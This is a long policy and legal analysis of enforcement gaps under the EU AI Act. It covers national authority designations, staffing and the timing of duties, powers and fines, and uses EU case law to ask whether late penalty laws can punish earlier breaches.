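# AI Rules Without Regulators: What Happens When Legal Duties Apply Before Anyone Can Enforce Them

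## What has to be in place before an AI duty can be enforced

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages, the last in August 2028. The law binds companies in all 27 member states, but national authorities are responsible for most of its enforcement, and each government had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. Many governments missed that date. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that in March 2026 the official list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. An enforcement vacuum exists where a duty already binds companies but no body can make them comply.

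### The AI Act in brief

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished tool, such as a program that sorts job applications. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers build them into many systems.

For AI systems, the duties depend on the risk. The *AI Act* page of the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists four risk levels. At the highest level, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build face databases. High-risk uses are legal under strict conditions. Annex III of the Act covers some of these uses, such as scoring exams, ranking job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Others involve AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex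 I, such as those on medical devices. Systems at the next level have only transparency duties. Image generators, for example, must mark their output. The Act does not regulate most other systems.

Providers of general-purpose models have their own duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have additional duties, such as model evaluation and risk assessment.

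Marcelin describes the resulting division of labour as a hybrid. Every member state needs at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the independent testers, called notified bodies, that assess certain high-risk products before sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. One market surveillance authority in each country also serves as the single point of contact for the public, Brussels and other countries. Only the AI Office, a part of the Commission, is responsible for general-purpose models.

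That line between systems and models has blurred since July 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a law amending the AI Act, made the AI Office solely responsible for systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also made the office solely responsible for systems within very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, for instance for police, border authorities and banks. A model developer's own chatbot is therefore mostly the AI Office's responsibility, while a national authority remains responsible for a hiring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model.

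### Why a directly binding law still needs national law

EU legislation comes mainly as directives and regulations. A directive sets an aim, and each member state must write it into national law before companies have to follow it. A regulation binds people and firms directly. The AI Act is a regulation, and its final article, published on ai-act-law.eu as *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, ends with the statement that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Companies must therefore comply even in a member state that has passed no AI statute of its own.

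The EU AI Act sets out the duties in full but leaves member states to choose the national enforcers. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, each member state must "establish or designate" its authorities. It can choose from a range of bodies, and Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, mentions competition authorities, data protection authorities and cybersecurity agencies as candidates. The choice must be made in a form that will hold up in court, so the national parliament has to pass a new law if existing law does not already empower the chosen body. The Act also sets maximum fines, but each member state must lay down the rules under which its own authorities impose them.

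Zenner counted 88 national responsibilities in the original Act, of which 18 concern setting up the governance system and 55 are categories of enforcement work. The 2026 amendments will have changed the exact count, but the task is still about as large.

Even the AI Office depends on national law for part of its work. To inspect the premises of a company whose AI system it supervises, it needs a judge's authorisation wherever national law requires one. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

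### The five links of enforcement

Enforcement needs a duty in force, a named authority, legal powers and penalties, staff and money, and a working procedure for complaints and cases. A failure in any one of these can stop a case.

Take the duty first. In October 2026 the Act's original bans were in force, and the better-prepared countries had authorities to police them. Suppose that such an authority had come across an app that turns ordinary photographs of women into nude images. The European Parliament and Council of the EU had added a ban on such apps to the Act in July, but it began only on 2 December. Until then the authority had no breach of that ban to pursue, however well equipped it was. (Other laws, including criminal law, may well have caught the app.)

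Countries can be at different stages of naming an authority. The survey *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* covers authorities that have been announced, proposed or designated. On the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page, an asterisk marks contact points whose national designation still awaits final adoption, and Austria's entry has been a dash. If the dash means that Austria also has no market surveillance authority, an Austrian worker who suspects an employer of using banned emotion-recognition software has nobody to complain to under the Act. Lacking a single point of contact also prevents a national authority from asking the AI Office to step in when it suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises, because the request must go through that contact point. The Office must reply to such requests within four months.

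In Germany, the regulator was known before its legal position was settled. Zenner reported in August 2024 that Germany had chosen its Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, as market surveillance authority. An older version of the agency's *Single point of contact* page described the contact point's future tasks as subject to a different decision by the new federal government or the legislature. A newer version, *Single Point of Contact*, describes the contact point as in place. An agency still waiting for its statute can publish guidance and answer questions, but it may have no legal means of compelling a company to hand over documents, and it cannot impose a fine without national penalty rules.

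*Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by companies, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. But a national authority cannot impose these fines until its country has adopted its own penalty rules.

The text of the Act published by the European Commission requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other fields, but it sets no headcount or minimum budget. Governments must report on their authorities' resources every two years, starting in August 2025, and these reports lead at most to a discussion among member states and "possible recommendations". Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources,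 but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the annual budget.

An authority with a clear statute, full powers and lawyers may still be unable to enforce an AI duty without someone who can test AI software. For example, it might question an employer about cameras that seem to read workers' emotions, and the employer might reply that the software detects only tiredness. If the authority has nobody who can test that claim and cannot pay for someone, it must either take the employer's word or leave the case open.

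Finally, enforcement needs procedures. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, but that right has little effect unless the authority has a way to receive complaints and rules on who opens a case. Companies need procedures too. When the European Parliament and Council of the EU widened the AI Office's responsibilities, they also set out the steps of a case. The Office must notify the company when it opens an investigation, send it preliminary findings before any decision against it, and give it access to the file. It may accept binding commitments from the company instead of finding non-compliance. It must publish its decisions, and the EU Court of Justice can review them. Without such steps, an authority might still issue a fine, but a company that never saw the evidence against it would have a strong argument for annulment.

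Not naming an authority is by far the easiest of these failures to spot, because the Commission publishes a list of those named. Understaffing and unfinished procedures are much harder to see from outside, so counts of named authorities probably overstate how ready countries are.

### When the duties, powers and fines begin

The things needed to enforce a duty do not all start on the same day, even under the Act's own schedule. Article 113 sets the main dates, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists what begins on each, and Zenner adds the date for older models.

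| Date | Duties that begin | Powers that begin | Fines that begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; AI literacy (measures to help staff understand the AI they use) | None | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for providers of new general-purpose models; governments must name authorities and adopt penalty rules | Notifying authorities can approve notified bodies | Fines for banned practices, where national penalty rules exist; none yet for model providers |
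| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and most of the remaining Act | Market surveillance, handling of complaints, and the AI Office's powers over models and certain systems | Fines for breaches of the transparency rules; fines on model providers, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-made content by generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | No new powers; existing ones extend to these duties | Up to €35 million or 7% for the new ban; up to €15 million or 3% for missing marks |
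| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment for new AI) in operation; models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | No new powers; the AI Office can enforce the model rules against older models | Fines on model providers extend to older models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and exams | No new powers; existing ones extend to these uses | Up to €15 million or 3% for most breaches |
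| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | No new powers; existing ones extend to these products | Up to €15 million or 3% for most breaches |

The two high-risk dates were postponed partly because national authorities were late, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledged.

Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and the chapter on penalties applied from the same day. But most of the surveillance powers are in Chapter IX, which did not apply until a year later, apart from an article on confidentiality. *Article 74* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the central article on market surveillance. Chapter IX also contains the right to complain and the AI Office's powers over model providers. So for twelve months, even a country that met the deadline had a named authority and rules on fines,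 but very little power under the AI Act to investigate anybody. The European Commission dates the start of enforcement to August 2026, for the bans as well as for the model rules.

A government that named its authority in June 2026 had thus broken the law for ten months without losing much actual enforcement under the Act. It presumably lost preparation time, since an authority cannot easily recruit specialists or draft procedures before it exists. After 2 August 2026, delay affects enforcement more directly, because until a country has an authority, nobody there can use the powers that the Act now provides.

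### Vacuum, grace period or inaction

An enforcement vacuum is a period in which a legal duty applies but no body can lawfully or practically enforce it. This happens when a country has not named an authority, or when the authority lacks the necessary powers or has no staff or procedures to use them. Developers of hiring tools do not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027, so the lack of a body to enforce them before then is not a vacuum.

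A grace period can look to a company much like any other gap in enforcement, but the legislator creates it on purpose and fixes its end in advance. Providers of new general-purpose models had one between August 2025 and August 2026, when their duties applied but the AI Office could not yet fine them.

The 2026 amendments use the term "grace period" more loosely. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the high-risk rules begin, it may go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. In that case the duty itself does not bind, and there is nothing to enforce. (For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.)

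The same duty can pass from a grace period into a vacuum. When the first bans began in February 2025, the Act deliberately delayed the fines and surveillance powers that would back them. Lawmakers intended the bans to be enforceable everywhere from August 2026, so where a country still has no authority, the gap is now due to its government's failure to act.

A regulator may also exist but decide not to act, perhaps because its evidence is weak or other cases are more urgent. Others can then ask for its reasons, which they can't do when no regulator is in place. For example, if the AI Office turns down a national authority's formal request to step in, it must explain why within the four-month limit.

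Authorities with a handful of employees and no investigations are hard to assess. Such an authority may say it had other priorities when it could not have run a case anyway, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it chose not to investigate or was unable to. The obvious place to check is the resource reports that governments must submit to the Commission.

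## Which countries have named AI supervisors, and which have not

A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most governments were behind. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that many had not announced a choice of authority. Others had announced one but had not put it into law. In September, Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, counted seven countries with a single point of contact on the European Commission's list: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. By April 2026 the Commission had added only Italy.

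The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website about the Act, has published the fullest count. On 17 June 2026 it listed nine countries as clear, meaning they had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. It listed another twelve as partly clear because they had a bill in progress, had made an announcement or had appointed only one of the two authorities. The remaining six had designated neither. The table compares the institute's count with the Commission's list.

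| Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | On the European Commission's list, April 2026 | On the list, national decision pending | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (9) | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania | Slovenia | Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta |
| Partly clear (12) | Latvia | Luxembourg, Spain | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
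| Unclear (6) | None | None | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Only four countries are complete on both lists. Of the nine clear countries, only Italy has more than ten million inhabitants, and together the nine have roughly a fifth of the EU's population. Germany's law came into force six weeks after the institute's update. By the institute's test, that makes Germany the tenth clear country and raises their combined share of the population to about two-fifths.

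Other countries have probably also made progress since June, when Greece was expecting a draft law and Poland's bill was halfway through parliament. On 18 November, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and of the bans at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate their work on the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So at least some authorities seem to have started work.

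### Why the tallies disagree

A government usually announces its AI supervisor, then names it in a bill, gets the bill through parliament and notifies the Commission. Each tally uses a different step to decide whether a country has named a supervisor.

Portugal had only announced its future market surveillance authority. Its secretary of state for digitalisation named the communications regulator for the role in September 2025, but the country still had no notifying authority in June 2026. The Czech government had put its choices in a bill. Finland had gone much further, with a law in force since 1 January 2026, but its entry on the Commission's list was still blank in April. The Commission listed Latvia's consumer protection agency as the contact point without marking the decision as pending, but the Future of Life Institute knew only of a ministry report suggesting that agency for the role.

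The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, keeps a directory with three categories: bodies that a country has officially designated, bodies that appear in a draft law or other formal communication, and countries with no official choice. The second category is very wide. It would include both Romania, whose government had adopted a memorandum proposing two authorities, and Poland, where the lower house of parliament had passed a complete bill.

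The tallies also cover different bodies. The Commission's list has one contact point per country and leaves out notifying authorities. Spain is on that list, but the Future of Life Institute rated it only partly clear because its notifying authority existed only in a draft law.

Someone with a complaint needs an authority with a legal mandate, so the institute's count is more useful to them, and for their purposes Finland is ready. But the AI Office and other countries' authorities need a contact point, and if Finland had not yet notified one, they may not have known whom to contact.

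### Denmark, both complete and unfinished

The institute lists Denmark as clear because of Law No. 467, which took effect on the day of the deadline. The law makes the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the lead market surveillance authority and Denmark's contact point. The data protection authority and the agency that runs the courts share the surveillance work with it.

The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The article focuses on the transparency rules that took effect four days before it was published, which require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes to carry a label. The ministry responsible for digitalisation told the paper that it was still working on designating authorities. The previous government had tabled a bill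 on supervision, but the bill lapsed with the general election in March 2026, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year.

Both accounts can be right if the 2025 law covered only the duties that already applied when it took effect, mainly the bans, and the lapsed bill was meant to cover the rest. The dates fit this reading, which would also explain why the Future of Life Institute credits Italy with the first national law implementing the Act, although Denmark's took effect two months earlier. If so, Danish workers who suspect their employer of using banned emotion-recognition software can turn to an authority, but there is no authority for people in Denmark to turn to about unlabelled deepfakes.

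Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that people in that second position have no real way to complain, even though the rules "are not symbolic" and apply now. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry was also unhappy, pointing out that companies cannot postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year. He wanted an authority in place partly so that companies could ask it what the rules require.

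Denmark's case shows that a country marked "clear" in the table can have named both kinds of authority and still have nobody responsible for a particular duty.

### The claim of 2,000 authorities

The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, reports far more authorities than any other source. CMS says that all member states notified their authorities as the Act requires, and that the EU then published a list of about 2,000. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's page, where 19 of the 27 contact points were blank in April 2026.

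The figure seems to come from the Commission's lists of bodies that enforce existing product rules. CMS refers to 38 categories of goods, from toys and lifts to crystal glass and footwear labels, and its examples include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. It is reasonable to count some of these bodies, because the authority that checks toys or lifts normally also checks any AI in them. But the product laws in Annex I do not cover crystal glass or footwear labels, so some of the 2,000 will probably never have an AI case. The others will have little to do under the Act until August 2028, when the rules for AI in products begin.

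CMS uses the number to point out that many authorities may read the same law in different ways. Under the Act, if one country's authority acts against a system and another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Even if the true number of active authorities is in the low hundreds, that procedure is likely to get some use.

The firm also counts 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. They are separate from the market surveillance authorities, but they can demand the documents that companies must keep on high-risk AI. All 27 countries had named these bodies by June 2026, since a government only had to publish a list of bodies that already existed. By contrast, naming a market surveillance authority often takes a new law, a budget and an agreement between ministries, which seem to have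 caused most of the delay.

### Germany, Ireland, Spain, Poland and Italy

Germany finished naming its supervisors almost a year late. An election in February 2025 brought a change of government, and the new digital ministry then had to agree the bill with the other ministries. Six weeks after the deadline, the ministry's draft (BMDS, 2025) still had a placeholder for the costs because the ministries had not agreed on them. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026. The Bundestag passed it in June (ntv, *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2026), and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, cleared it in July. According to Schäfer's article *Bundesnetzagentur*, on the technology site ComputerBase, the law entered into force on 29 July, four days before the main surveillance powers under the Act began.

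The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates energy and telecoms networks, is responsible for everything the law does not assign to another authority. It enforces the bans and the transparency rules, and it will supervise AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The financial regulator BaFin oversees banks and insurers, the federal states' media authorities oversee media companies, and existing product authorities oversee the products they already regulate. The Bundesnetzagentur also runs a central complaints desk that forwards each case to the right authority.

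While the bill was still in preparation, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch told legislators that Germany could not effectively enforce the bans that had applied since February 2025, because it had no body to take complaints. That was true, but even if Germany had named an authority on time, the authority would have had hardly any powers before August 2026.

Ireland was much faster because it began with a ministerial order, Statutory Instrument No. 366 of 2025. The order made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities and the enterprise minister the single point of contact. Legislation took longer. The government had introduced its AI Bill by early July 2026, according to Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). A month later, the government appointed a chairwoman and board for a new national AI Office, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board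 of new AI body* (2026). This office, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office, is to coordinate the 15 authorities and take over as the single point of contact.

An Irish Times editorial (2026) described this model as spreading the burden widely. Its advantage is that each regulator already knows its sector. But several of the 15 regulators may see only a few AI cases a year, too few to justify hiring specialists, so the model's success will depend heavily on how much technical help the new office can give them.

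Spain started earliest, founding its AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. Three years later, Spain's law implementing the Act was still a bill. The Commission still listed Spain's designation as pending in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute still described the law as a draft in June. The bill would make AESIA responsible for most of the bans, for the transparency rules and for five of the eight areas of high-risk use in Annex III, with other bodies covering the rest.

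Poland chose to create a new body, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The lower house adopted the necessary law on 11 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, and sent it to the upper house. If the law takes effect, the commission will still have to find premises, staff and a chair before it can open a case. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur had all of these before Germany's law passed. Poland's gap in enforcement will therefore probably continue after its law takes effect.

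Italy relied on existing agencies. Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October of that year, made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. The central bank and the regulators for securities and insurance supervise AI in their own sectors. Italy was the first large member state to finish, only about two months late.

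Starting early mattered less than passing a law. Spain had an agency three years before one chamber of Poland's parliament passed a bill, but in June 2026 neither country had completed its designations.

### Posts, money and skills

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur will need 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts to supervise AI, according to *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses (8. Ausschuss) gemäß § 96 der Geschäftsordnung* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report by members of the Bundestag's budget committee. The report puts staff and overheads at about €6.6 million a year. Running costs, such as IT systems, a link to the EU's database of AI systems, and a regulatory sandbox for testing new AI, add €6.5 million a year. There is also €7 million in one-off spending.

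An early draft of the law estimated 99.7 specialist posts. That number was later cut by almost two-thirds, a large reduction for an agency that must monitor the whole German market outside the specially regulated sectors, though the drafts may have assigned somewhat different tasks. During the final negotiations, the Bundestag added two posts to the government's figure. The law also provides for a review that could lead to more.

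But the Bundesnetzagentur is only part of the German system. The committee's members also estimated 13 new posts at the federal cybersecurity office, eight at a technical service agency for the security authorities and five at the institute for occupational safety. The yearly cost across all levels of government is about €49.4 million, two-thirds of which falls on the federal states and municipalities. Germany's capacity will therefore depend heavily on budgets the federal government does not control.

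These numbers are estimates of need rather than counts of current staff. The federal ministries are supposed to find the money and posts within their own budgets and settle the details in the budget rounds of the coming years. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband welcomed the choice of a single main authority but called for it to build capacity quickly. The association represents product-testing companies, so it has an interest in active supervision, but its concern about speed is fair. The high-risk rules for hiring and education begin in December 2027, less than a year and a half after the agency's mandate starts.

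Skills are harder to measure than posts. Of the Bundesnetzagentur's specialist posts, 24 are in the highest grade of the civil service, which normally requires a master's degree, but a lawyer and a machine-learning engineer can both meet that condition. Germany plans to address the shortage by concentrating expertise in a centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which will help other authorities with difficult cases and try to keep their interpretations of the law consistent. The security authorities' technical agency is to get €850,000 for equipment such as powerful workstations and analysis software.

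Without such help, some of the Act's powers may exist only on paper. Market surveillance authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code if they need it to judge compliance and the documents are not enough. CMS doubts that most authorities could understand the code, which may be enormous and constantly changing. The firm also thinks such demands would almost always be disproportionate, a view that favours companies facing inspections. Even so, an authority with two or three generalists will probably have to rely on the developer's own documents.

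Several bodies began building expertise before they had any powers. Austria set up an AI Service Desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and a 2023 government plan indicated that the desk would later become a market surveillance authority. By June 2026 Austria had still not appointed one. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate published joint recommendations on how to organise supervision, and the draft law of April 2026 gives them the coordinating role. Lithuania has run pilots of its own sandbox. This preparation shortens the start-up period once a law passes and gives companies advice in the meantime. But a service desk cannot order a company to withdraw a banned system, and staff who have spent years advising companies may find it awkward to start fining them.

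### Are ministries and security agencies independent enough?

The Act requires national authorities to work independently, impartially and without bias, but it lets each country choose the type of body. Some governments have chosen bodies that are part of the government or answer to it. Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority. Italy's cybersecurity agency answers to the prime minister, and Spain's AESIA belongs to the digital ministry.

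One practical argument for choosing a ministry or an existing agency is that it has staff and a budget from the first day. Hungary was ready while several countries with more elaborate plans were not. For ordinary products such as lifts, a supervisor's independence from the manufacturer also matters more than its independence from the government, because few people would worry that a minister wants to protect an unsafe product.

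A supervisor that answers to the government has a conflict of interest when the state itself uses the AI. Some of the Act's bans bind public bodies directly, including the ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places. To enforce them, the supervisor would have to investigate another department of the same government, possibly over a project the cabinet had approved. An enterprise minister has a milder conflict with companies, since the job includes attracting investment from the firms the ministry is supposed to police.

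The Act is stricter about who supervises high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, requiring a data protection authority or a body with comparable guarantees of independence. The German government's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), gives this role to an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur.

Germany could have given the work to its federal data protection commissioner instead. The Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute for the digital society, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur because it already exists and is independent, but noted that the commissioner is independent too. In its draft, the ministry gave two reasons for not choosing the commissioner. It wanted to avoid splitting responsibility between authorities, and it thought data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation.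 The first reason is weak, since the bill divides supervision among many bodies anyway. The second is stronger for toys and machines than for police software, where most of the difficult questions concern personal data and civil rights.

The bill that the Bundesregierung sent to the Bundestag in March 2026 also contained an exception for federal tax and customs authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspected that one of them was breaking the Act with AI used in tax matters, it could use its enforcement powers only with the agreement of the finance ministry, which is in charge of these authorities. It could set the ministry a deadline to reply. If the two had not agreed by then, responsibility for the case would pass to the ministry, which could therefore take over an investigation by withholding its agreement.

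## Whether the duty binds, and whether a later regulator can punish earlier breaches

A company that breaks the AI Act in a country without a regulator is still breaking the law. It is less certain whether a regulator that starts work later can fine the company for that breach. That depends mainly on whether the country already had penalty rules when the breach happened.

A hypothetical employer runs call centres and has a turnover of €200 million a year. It uses software that infers from workers' faces and voices whether they are bored, angry or cheerful. The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, and the employer has no such reason. The employer uses the software from 2 February 2025, the day the ban took effect, until 31 March 2027. Its country's law on AI penalties starts late, on 1 January 2027, when the employer has already been breaking the ban for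 23 months.

### The ban applies without any national law

The AI Act's closing words make it binding and directly applicable throughout the EU. They come from the EU's founding treaties and are now in Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Jean Monnet Program's *Teaching Material* (2005), a collection for students of EU law, prints the same sentence under the article's old number, 249.

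In 1973, the EU Court of Justice explained what those words mean when a government is slow to act. *Fratelli Variola Spa v Amministrazione Delle Finanze Dello Stato* concerned a charge on imported goods unloaded in Italian ports. The Court held that a regulation applies "in favour of or against those subject to it" whether or not a country has written it into national law. It also held that a government may not change the date on which a regulation starts to apply without express permission, because the rules have to begin everywhere at the same time. The employer has therefore been breaking the law since 2 February 2025, even though its parliament had done nothing by then.

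A government cannot suspend the ban informally either. In 1977 the Court repeated the rule in *Amsterdam Bulb Bv v Produktschap Voor Siergewassen*, a Dutch case about minimum export prices, and added that member states may not "allow or tolerate an exemption" from EU law. If the employer's labour ministry had announced in 2025 that it would overlook emotion recognition until the new law passed, the software would still have been illegal, though the employer could later cite the announcement to argue for a smaller fine.

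The Commission takes the same view of the bans. It approved draft guidelines on them on 4 February 2025, and the cover note to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) describes the bans as "directly applicable as from 2 February 2025". A law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, adds that people affected by a banned system could already go to a national court, although regulators had no powers yet. Pingen (2025) points out in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the guidelines are not binding. On this question, however, the Court's case law supports them.

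Lawmakers could have suspended the bans in 2026, when they postponed the high-risk rules, but they left them in force.

### The penalties need a national law

Some provisions of a regulation are incomplete until governments fill them in. The European Court of Justice's *Azienda Agricola Monte Arcosu Srl v Regione Autonoma della Sardegna* (2001) concerned a company that had bought farmland in Sardinia and wanted to join an official register of full-time farmers. Registration would have lowered its tax on the purchase and made farm aid easier to get. An EU regulation set minimum conditions for individual farmers, such as earning at least half their income from the holding. It left member states to define which companies counted as full-time farmers, and Italy had not adopted a definition that covered limited companies.

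The Court accepted that regulations generally take effect without national measures. But here Italy still had a choice to make, and the company could not claim a right whose content depended on that choice.

Under this test, the ban on emotion recognition is complete, because an employer can find out what it may not do from the Act alone. The rules on fines are incomplete, because Article 99 leaves them to national law (*Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the amended text). A country can include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines, and it can have courts impose the fines instead of authorities if its legal system works that way. The Act itself sets only upper limits and a list of factors to consider.

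Arguably, the fines apply directly even without national measures. Under Article 99, breaches of the bans "shall be subject to administrative fines" up to the limit, which reads like a complete rule. An authority with a general power to fine companies under existing national law might try to rely on it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) considered the position uncertain when the penalty chapter began to apply, because the Act does not clearly empower regulators to impose these fines without national measures.

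The 2026 amendments slightly weaken the argument. They took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the opening paragraph of Article 99 now expressly mentions administrative fines among the measures that national rules may include. That wording suggests that the power to fine comes from national law. The AI Act's drafters could have copied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which itself gives each data protection authority the power to fine.

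### No penalty without an earlier legal basis

Once the national law starts in January 2027, the authority will want to know how far back it can punish breaches. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid convicting anyone of a crime for an act that was not an offence when they committed it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time.

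The European Court of Justice has been strict with governments that are late in implementing EU law and then try to punish someone. In *Criminal proceedings against Tullio Ratti* (1979), Italy was prosecuting the head of a solvents company under an old labelling law. He had followed a newer EU directive that Italy should already have put into national law, and the Court held that Italy could not punish him for doing so.

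The 1987 case *Criminal proceedings against Kolpinghuis Nijmegen BV* is closer to the employer's. In August 1984 a Dutch café company stocked "mineral water" made from tap water and carbon dioxide. An EU directive reserved the name "natural mineral water" for officially recognised water from the ground. The Netherlands should have implemented the directive by 17 July 1984, three weeks before the alleged offence, but did so only in August 1985. The prosecutor charged the company under a municipal food rule and cited the directive in support. The Court ruled that a directive cannot create or increase anyone's criminal liability without a national law to implement it.

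*Kolpinghuis* concerned a directive, which binds only governments. The AI Act is a regulation, so the more important precedent for the employer's case is the European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against X* (2004). Austrian customs officers had seized suspected counterfeits, and Rolex and other brand owners asked for criminal investigations. An EU regulation prohibited trade in such goods and required member states to introduce penalties. The Court held that the prohibition covered goods that were only passing through Austria between two countries outside the EU. But if Austrian law did not itself prohibit such transit, Austrian courts could not punish it criminally, even if that gap in Austrian law breached EU law.

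*Sic Transit Gloria* (2004), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, explains why the Court treated the regulation like a directive in this case. The prohibition applied directly, but the penalties depended on national law. The AI Act has the same structure, so the employer's lawyers would probably cite this case first.

The authority is unlikely to succeed by replying that the Austrian case was about criminal penalties while its own fines are administrative. In Könecke, a farm-aid case from 1984, the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. European courts also look at how severe a penalty is, whatever it is called, and €35 million is a severe fine. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledged that breaches of the bans they were adding could lead to penalties "of a criminal nature" under Article 99, and reminded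 member states not to punish the same conduct twice.

A better argument for the authority is that the employer had fair warning. The regulation on counterfeits left the penalties entirely to member states, whereas the AI Act has set out the ban, the maximum fine and the factors for calculating it since its publication in July 2024. In early 2025, a company could look up what it would be risking from August of that year. On this view, the national law of January 2027 only determines who collects the fine, and its late arrival gives nobody a right to go unpunished.

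This is a serious argument, and the 2004 judgment does not fully resolve it. But a national penalty law sets how breaches are punished as well as who collects the fines. The employer's country could have chosen a warning for a first breach, or a scale of fines far below the maximum, and nobody could have known in 2025 what it would choose. Courts also tend to resolve doubts about penalties in favour of the accused, so the employer would probably win on the 23 months before January 2027.

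The country's parliament could not avoid this result by backdating its law. A national law that implements an EU regulation must comply with the Charter, so a court would have to disregard a clause that introduced fines for earlier conduct.

Companies with less obvious breaches have another defence. In an earlier case, also called *Criminal proceedings against X* (1996), the Court ruled out prosecution for conduct that the law does not clearly define as culpable. This would not help the call-centre employer, whose software does exactly what the Act forbids. A haulage firm whose cameras detect drivers' tiredness, and perhaps their bad moods, would have a better chance.

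### Orders to stop

An authority can do much more about a breach with an order than with a fine. An order to switch the software off applies to its current use, so the protection against retroactive punishment does not apply. The authority has to show that the use is illegal now, and it does not matter that the employer installed the software before the country had a regulator.

The Act's surveillance powers began on 2 August 2026, five months before the employer's country gets its penalty law in January 2027. If the government had already named an authority, as Ireland did by ministerial order, then from August that authority could in principle order the employer to stop. If the government instead waits to name one in the penalty law, nobody can give that order under the Act until January.

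Even a named authority may have its powers challenged. The AI Act relies for many of its inspection powers on the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which requires member states to give those powers to their authorities. An existing product inspectorate will normally have them already, but a newly chosen ministry or agency may not. An employer that received an order from such a body would have reason to ask which national law gave it those powers.

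An order also has less force without a penalty law. If the employer ignores it in October 2026, the authority cannot impose a fine under Article 99. Some countries have general administrative laws that let an authority demand a payment for each day or week of disobedience. Such payments are easier to defend than a backdated fine because they are meant to make the employer comply from now on, and the employer can avoid them by obeying.

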